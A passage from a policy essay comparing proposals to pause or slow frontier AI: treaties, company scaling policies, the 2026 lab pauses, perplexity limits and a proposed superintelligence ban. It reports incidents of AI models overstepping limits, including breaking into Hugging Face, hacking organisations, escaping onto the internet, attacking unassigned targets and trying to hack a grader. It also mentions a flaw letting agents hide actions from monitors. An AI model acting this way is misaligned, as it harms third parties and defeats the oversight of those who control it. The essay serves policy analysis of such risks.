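People could keep using existing AI systems, and companies could keep selling access to them. Chip factories could stay open under supervision. The agreement would also allow new AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Developers of such systems could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP with the technical body's permission. This exemption is much wider than the one for biology that Yudkowsky was willing to consider in 2023. Under the draft treaty, two-thirds of the council would have had to approve each exemption. In the later agreement, the Director-General would judge whether an activity was safe, and either the United States or China could veto the decision.

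The ban would apply to armed forces and intelligence agencies, but the draft treaty lets inspectors use less intrusive checks at sensitive sites if they can still confirm that nobody there is training prohibited models. Its drafters acknowledge that other countries might think this unfair.

### Enforcement and withdrawal

Under the draft treaty, a government that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation, and the accused would have five days to respond. The accuser could also ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but it would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

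If the council confirmed a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up some of its AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Countries could also restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas, or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could carry out narrowly targeted cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. Yudkowsky had also told governments to be prepared to do this.

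Under the draft treaty, any country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, under supervision. The drafters had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They found no clear precedent for such strict withdrawal terms. They also mention stronger safeguards that they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's data centres, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

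## Pauses triggered by capability thresholds

Scher and colleagues chose to cap compute as a substitute for limiting AI capabilities. Supporters of a capability-triggered pause would limit capabilities directly, by testing the models that developers train.

### How the design works

Developers who adopt this plan name a dangerous ability in advance, choose tests that would reveal it, list the safeguards a model with that ability would need, and promise to stop if the ability appears before the safeguards are ready. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, promoted the idea in 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, and called such a plan a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic published the first one that September. Other leading companies followed with their own, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, although no American law required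 them to.

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes two of the levels. A model at ASL-2 can give some instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably, and not in more detail than a web search would. A model at ASL-3 could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Once a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect its code better and block dangerous answers. If the company could not do this at once, it had to weaken the model deliberately or postpone the release.

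A company can stop by withholding a finished model or by interrupting training. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its policy could require it to pause training too. The difference matters because a model can do harm before its release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face's computers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The model was unreleased, so a rule covering only releases would not have prevented the attack.

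Thresholds are harder to set when the fear is that AI will speed up its own development. In 2025 Anthropic set one at the point where a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes setting the threshold at AI that could make software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Such a system would probably have to automate more than three-quarters of AI research tasks. Companies can now use the chips a rival owns to estimate how fast it is moving, and everyone has to wait for new chips and investment. Very fast software progress would weaken both checks.

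### The case for waiting

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can agree to the same if-then commitment, because each expects it to require a pause only when dangerous AI arrives, whether that is next year or decades away. METR pitched the idea in 2023 both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry.

The commitment also gives developers a reason to prepare, because a company that wants to keep training must have its safeguards ready by the time it reaches the threshold. A six-month pause would end on schedule even if developers had not used the time to prepare.

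Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the extra time. Models at the time were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he considered the latest models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. A pause triggered by a dangerous capability gives researchers an example of that capability to study.

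Early rules can also address the wrong risks. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalled that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. He feared that a law written then would have created pointless paperwork while overlooking the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results, which lawmakers could later use to write stricter rules.

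The case for waiting assumes that tests will reveal the danger in time, which advocates of a halt doubt. It also assumes that the company will keep its promise to pause after a bad result, when its newest model is probably most valuable and stopping costs the most.

### What became of the promises

Anthropic had to make that choice in February 2025. Its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own releases, and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. According to Infobae, Amodei called the delay painful. Anthropic deserves some credit for running the tests, but a week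 is short, and after the result it did not have to decide whether to pause for longer.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. The policy was supposed to work this way, but Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete pointed out that the company had not defined it in the way originally promised, which included early-warning tests. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had superseded the promise, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The company had disclosed the change only in a marked-up copy of the policy, available through a link.

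Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy. The company rebuilt the document around risk reports and a safety roadmap, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

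The exception reflects the same fear of rivals that led the Future of Life Institute to ask every laboratory to stop at once, but it could apply so often that the rule would have little effect. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a significant lead means more than a few months, Anthropic will almost never have one.

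In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei had not explained why he thought he would notice if he were wrong. An if-then commitment is meant to solve this problem by specifying the evidence in advance, but Amodei's new promise specifies none.

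OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the top threshold for hacking, which OpenAI calls Critical, if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, OpenAI commits to delaying its release or adding safeguards until the risk falls.

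On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached this level. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

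OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities. This was consistent with the if-then design, which allows a company to continue once it has adequate safeguards. But OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether its safeguards were adequate, and was revising the rules at the time. Astra's case shows that a threshold can delay work and prompt better security, but not that it can stop a company that wants to continue.

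### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted their own work twice in the second half of 2026.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | OpenAI |
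| Anthropic, summer | Probably break-ins by Claude during security tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got onto the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic |

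OpenAI explained its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Meanwhile, it strengthened its research environments and had people attack them to find weaknesses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the largest planned run remained on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Some work on Astra had to wait until engineers moved it to more secure systems.

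During this period OpenAI also set up a much faster trigger. Automated monitors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to other programs that investigate. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it covers. This works like a capability-triggered pause for a single task, and it may be easier to obey because stopping one task is far less disruptive than stopping a company's main training run.

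Anthropic described its summer pause in a post of 31 August. It stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability, and for several weeks it paused some of the riskier environments it used for reinforcement learning. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. It found the hacks by reviewing 141,000 test runs.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced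 this only on 23 October. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

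No capability threshold triggered Anthropic's November delay. Amodei wanted the company to meet a higher standard of safety before pretraining its next model, and he will extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress in January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research runs have continued. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

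Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" by industry standards. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% the day he announced the delay. Other news may have affected the price, but the delay evidently did not cause a sell-off.

Only OpenAI's August pause had a capability threshold among its triggers, and even then the Hugging Face attack came first. The companies mostly stopped because something had already gone wrong. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks and survive, which many people had doubted. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year because of a test result.

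### From promises to law

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that supported slowing down but did not ask for a halt. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, as saying that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate." They evidently expected AI development to accelerate sharply and wanted to limit the acceleration. Another person quoted there preferred to talk about a speed limit rather than a pause, but did not know how to impose or measure such a limit.

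Amodei's position became stricter over the year. In June he wanted an agency modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent testers would examine models above a compute threshold for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a dangerous model. He thought tougher rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

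By September two developments had convinced him that companies had to slow down. He believed that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, had greatly accelerated progress since the summer. And in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to work on alignment.

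Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of development, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei expected legislation to be slow, so he wanted companies to agree on standards in the meantime. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support.

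In November Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block training as well as releases, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. A regulator would set capability thresholds, and the law would prohibit training or deploying models above them unless safety and security had improved to match. The proposal keeps the if-then design of 2023 but gives the government decisions that companies had kept for themselves.

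An alternative to capability thresholds is to limit the computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, prefers this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgements about safety while the science of risk assessment is immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own. His objection to thresholds is persuasive for the next few years, because a regulator can count chips today but there is no agreed way to establish that a model's safeguards match its abilities.

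In the longer run his colleagues would prefer to regulate risk directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that independent assessors could enforce a ceiling, for example that each company must cause less than a 1% existential risk a month. A company that stayed just under that ceiling for a year would still cause a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²), and several companies might do so at once. The example mainly shows how precise the assessors would need to be, since they would have to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk of an event that has never happened.

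Enforcement worries thezvi more than the choice of threshold. The main companies already test their models, and a careless company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously. He also thinks the companies have not given their embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He strongly supports two of Amodei's conditions: that states remain free to pass stricter laws, and that complying with federal rules not protect a company from being sued.

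### Waiting periods

Unlike a threshold, Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model before using it to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. The wait would give people some time to study each generation before it helped build the next. The rule is meant to slow the cycle before it reaches "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement or understanding.

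Anthropic has adopted a 14-day pause as an experiment. During those two weeks it will not use a new model that advances the frontier to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver needed to stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h.

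Häggström supposed that six more generations of Claude might bring AI to the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait for permission to use the new one.

Lifland's estimates are lower. In his computer model of AI progress, a 60–90 day rule that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day rule, if it applied throughout the period, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. He stressed that these estimates are highly uncertain.

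In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. It is consistent with Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial, because Amodei was describing how much ground a company could lose to its competitors, while Lifland was asking how much time everyone else would gain. The delay could therefore hurt Anthropic's competitive position and still do little to reduce the danger.

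WPXI also reported that METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI itself. This supports Amodei's reason for wanting a speed limit, but it also suggests that a fixed wait would take up a larger share of each development cycle as research sped up. If AI did a year's research in a month, a 60-day wait would take up most of the cycle.

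Economic theory offers some support for limiting speed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who must control a technology while companies learn about it privately, both by using it more and by waiting. The paper proves that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the technology can grow, gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the learning process. The regulator would still need to measure growth, and there is no agreed unit for AI.

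### Movable limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI proposed a pause of this kind on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that all developers measure their models by perplexity and agree on limits that nobody would cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, the company built on this idea in *People must remain in control of the future*.

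Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in text that it has not seen in training. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p* each time, then for *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. The scores below come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The last column converts them into the geometric average probability that the model gives to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

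| What OpenAI observed or expects | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning | 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model: answers to long-standing mathematical questions | 0.76 | 47% |
| Future models: new abilities that OpenAI cannot yet name | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP because a limit on it would count pretraining progress from chips, human ideas or automated research. Developers can also measure it during pretraining, before they have a finished model to test. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, thought it much better than compute for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

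The measure's main weakness is that it ignores post-training. OpenAI's published scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the company's models had become far more capable by learning to reason. If governments had relied on perplexity alone in those years, their limit would hardly have constrained anyone. Pachocki accepts this, and OpenAI would use the measure alongside other tests.

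In *What is perplexity metric*, Mint acknowledges further problems. Companies use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare, which matters a great deal when a few hundredths separate one set of abilities from the next. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements should bring larger jumps in ability. Regulators would have to set each new limit closer to the last without knowing how close was safe.

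OpenAI calls these limits movable because it would raise them as safety techniques and human capabilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, OpenAI would ask whether people can still monitor the model. Developers now do this partly by reading a model's intermediate reasoning, and Pachocki wants a successor to this method before anyone goes further. He expects existing ways of checking alignment to get worse as models become better at recognising tests. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could advance pretraining too quickly for safety work to keep up.

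The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. It also complains that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals follow. Amodei has the same complaint and argues that only a law can make everyone comply. OpenAI wants shared standards too, but according to UA.News it has not explained what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that crossed a limit.

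## Campaigns to stop until safety is shown, or for good

Amodei's and OpenAI's plans would let companies keep building more capable models as long as they showed adequate safeguards at each step. Campaign groups want governments to stop the most advanced work now and let it restart only if someone shows that it is safe, though some campaigners want the halt to be permanent.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed a pause on training AI more powerful than GPT-4, to last until people knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. A system would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it met any one of three tests:

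- It has more than 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers (mostly weights) that training sets.
- Its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Its expected abilities exceed those of GPT-4.

The test of expected abilities would catch developers who used better methods to beat GPT-4 with less compute, but it would be the hardest to apply, which is why Scher and colleagues settled for a compute cap. The pause would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition that helps doctors diagnose cancer.

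PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would have to approve each deployment and each training run above a certain size, which the group suggests setting at one billion parameters. That threshold looks far too low. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of text, so training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 chip could do in three or four days. The agency would have to license students' work, and inspectors would struggle to find anyone who trained a model without applying.

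The group wants individual countries to act before there is a treaty, starting with the United States, or even California alone, because nearly all the leading developers are there. It doesn't expect any country to hold back for long while others continue, so a national pause would be a first step towards a global one. It also acknowledges that a badly designed pause could backfire.

PauseAI's plan, like the 2023 letter, uses GPT-4 as its yardstick. The letter first asked laboratories to stop voluntarily for at least six months, whereas PauseAI appeals directly to governments and sets no length for the stop. PauseAI wants a long stop for a reason close to MIRI's. In a talk on the proposed treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher said that plans in which American companies race to stay ahead of China might leave only a couple of months to solve every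 safety problem.

PauseAI and MIRI would use many of the same methods to detect violations, including chip tracking, data-centre inspections and protection or rewards for whistleblowers. But PauseAI wants all countries to join from the start, while MIRI would begin with the United States and China. PauseAI's FLOP limit is ten times MIRI's 10²⁴, and its proposal lacks detailed rules like MIRI's for challenge inspections, sanctions and withdrawal.

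The two also disagree about whether safety would be enough. The MIRI agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. PauseAI would also require strong democratic control, because it considers superintelligence too powerful for any one company or country. Under a version of its text quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, a large enough group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it was safe, and could object to the instructions it received or the values its developers gave it.

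PauseAI has since changed its main demand. In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) called for a "temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems", without mentioning GPT-4. By then several companies were selling models better than GPT-4, so the old wording had probably become awkward. The new wording is vaguer, because the most powerful systems change from year to year. "Temporary" also makes the demand sound milder than it is, because the condition for resuming stayed the same, and PauseAI had explained in 2024 that alignment might be unsolvable and that governments should then never allow the training.

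A long stop would need wider controls as training became cheaper. PauseAI expects that developers will eventually be able to train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. Governments could then no longer enforce a stop by tracking chips. The group therefore suggests that they consider limiting improvements in chips and banning the publication of algorithms that make training much more efficient. It notes that governments already ban some information, such as illegal pornography. But these algorithms may be harder to identify than illegal images, because even experts may not know what an algorithm can do until someone trains a large model with it.

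### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which is much shorter than the institute's 2023 letter. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments should not lift until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action*, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by the Marketing AI Institute.

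Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* reports that more than 850 people had signed the statement when the institute released it. They included Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Virgin founder Richard Branson, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Support crossed party lines, with signatures from Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

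A short statement is easier for such different people to sign, but it leaves a lot open. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the demand as a ban until the technology is safe, while Ammon News described it as a pause. The demand would not necessarily stop any frontier training run today, because it applies only to superintelligence and sets no compute or capability threshold. Companies could keep training larger models until somebody decided that the next one might be superintelligent. The institute's own descriptions of superintelligence also differ. Its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, describes it as able to outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's introduction, reposted in *AI researchers call for ban on super intelligence development*,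 uses "essentially all".

That introduction also explains why the signatories want public support as well as scientific agreement. It lists human extinction and the loss of control, concerns that a proof of safety might settle. It also lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, which could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

### Aguirre and Miotti on what not to build

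Aguirre (2026), the institute's director, argued in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that companies could build controllable tools that advance science and cure diseases, but were instead in a "race-to-replace". He asked every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, and to license other systems. Companies would get a licence only if they could guarantee, before development and again before release, that the system was safe and controllable. Governments would bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets, and executives could face criminal charges if their systems did significant harm.

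Aguirre objects to building systems that people cannot control, and thinks people can get most of what they want from AI without them. His argument doesn't depend on how soon superintelligence might arrive. But the line between a tool and a replacement is hard to draw in practice. A coding assistant that obeys its user is a controllable tool. If engineers at an AI company use it to build its successor, it also contributes to recursive self-improvement. A regulator would have to judge how people used the system as well as what it could do.

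Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also wants a prohibition. His TIME article of 23 September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". This challenges capability-triggered pauses. Amodei argues that dangerous models give researchers something to study, but Miotti worries that governments will keep treating each incident as a warning and never act. The Hugging Face attack gives his view some support, because it led to pauses of only a few weeks.

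ControlAI's position has a more technical background than the article suggests. In 2023, two years before MIRI's draft, Miotti and Akash Wasil published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which combined ideas from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Countries would agree not to develop any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of computing power, and a separate "Danger Threshold" would trigger regulation. A compute cap would be much easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence itself because it would stop specific training runs. ControlAI has also backed a plan to delay superintelligence for twenty years.

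### Bans with no end

Stop AI, a self-described non-violent civil resistance organisation, wants governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI, which it calls AGI. It hopes to prevent human extinction, mass job loss and "many other problems", and it wants human thought always to keep its leading place. Proof that companies' systems were safe would not satisfy the group.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in Congress later that month. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill combines a permanent ban on some systems with a temporary pause on others, although news reports call the ban permanent.

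According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public, until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. If the pause on modifications had no exceptions, companies could not retrain a released model to fix a dangerous flaw.

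After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause would therefore end once there was a regulator, even if nobody had solved alignment, which is a much weaker condition than PauseAI's. Like the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, it would give governments time to set up oversight, but it would be mandatory and have no minimum length.

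The permanent ban covers superintelligence and some systems that fall short of it, under a definition the sponsors narrowed between the announcement and the introduction of the bill. An early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have covered Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. By 23 September the sponsors were describing a system that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. That wording still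 doesn't specify whether a system must outperform an average person or the best expert.

The sponsors would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. It also reports that people could not own or fund a prohibited system.

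This part of the bill could matter more than the ban on superintelligence, because current models, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 models and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, already come close to several of the characteristics. Officials might therefore treat some existing models as prohibited precursors. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and could order systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. So it might repair a prohibited model without destroying it.

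People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

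The sponsors argue that companies have broken their own promises. In its September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each committed to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. The claim was a little unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both paused some work that summer, but the office was right that the companies alone decided when their pauses ended.

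Some supporters of regulation thought the bill went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but said that a "more measured approach" was necessary, Roll Call reported. President Trump had told the United Nations the day before that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause and a ban on "day 1". The bill was still in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

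### "Not until" and "never"

A later Congress could still repeal the "permanent" ban if it thought superintelligence had become safe. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, points out that this would take new legislation, whereas the pause would end once the regulator was ready. Developers could not end the ban by producing evidence of safety, as they could under PauseAI's proposal. Sanders has also proposed a conditional halt. In March 2026 he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026).

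Some supporters of the ban don't think it should last forever. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, wrote in a statement supporting the bill that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. The main reason to leave the question open is that if superintelligence could go extremely right, a permanent ban would give up great benefits. Later generations may also know far more than people do now about how to control AI, and a conditional ban would let them decide.

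Stop AI's concerns go beyond safety, since a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly could still leave most people without work. This is a good reason to require more than technical evidence of safety, but it doesn't clearly justify a permanent ban, because a future public might find a way to share the benefits and decide it wanted the technology. A ban on smarter-than-human AI also wouldn't necessarily protect jobs, since less capable systems could replace many workers too.

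The actor Stephen Fry gave a different reason for caution when he signed the Statement on Superintelligence. He said superintelligence would by definition be a power that people "could neither understand nor control". If he is right, the signatories' condition can never be met and their prohibition would be permanent. Even an impossible condition might do harm, because companies would have a strong incentive to claim they had met it. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause once keeping it looked too burdensome, and a government under pressure from a rival could do the same.

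PauseAI and Stop AI would both keep superintelligence banned if nobody finds a way to make it safe, but they disagree about what should happen if somebody does. This difference would affect research from the start. A government that hoped to lift the ban one day would need scientists to work on controlling very capable AI, and would probably have to let them experiment on some of it under supervision. If the ban were meant to be permanent, the government would have much less reason to risk such experiments.

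## Slowdowns and stops of planned length

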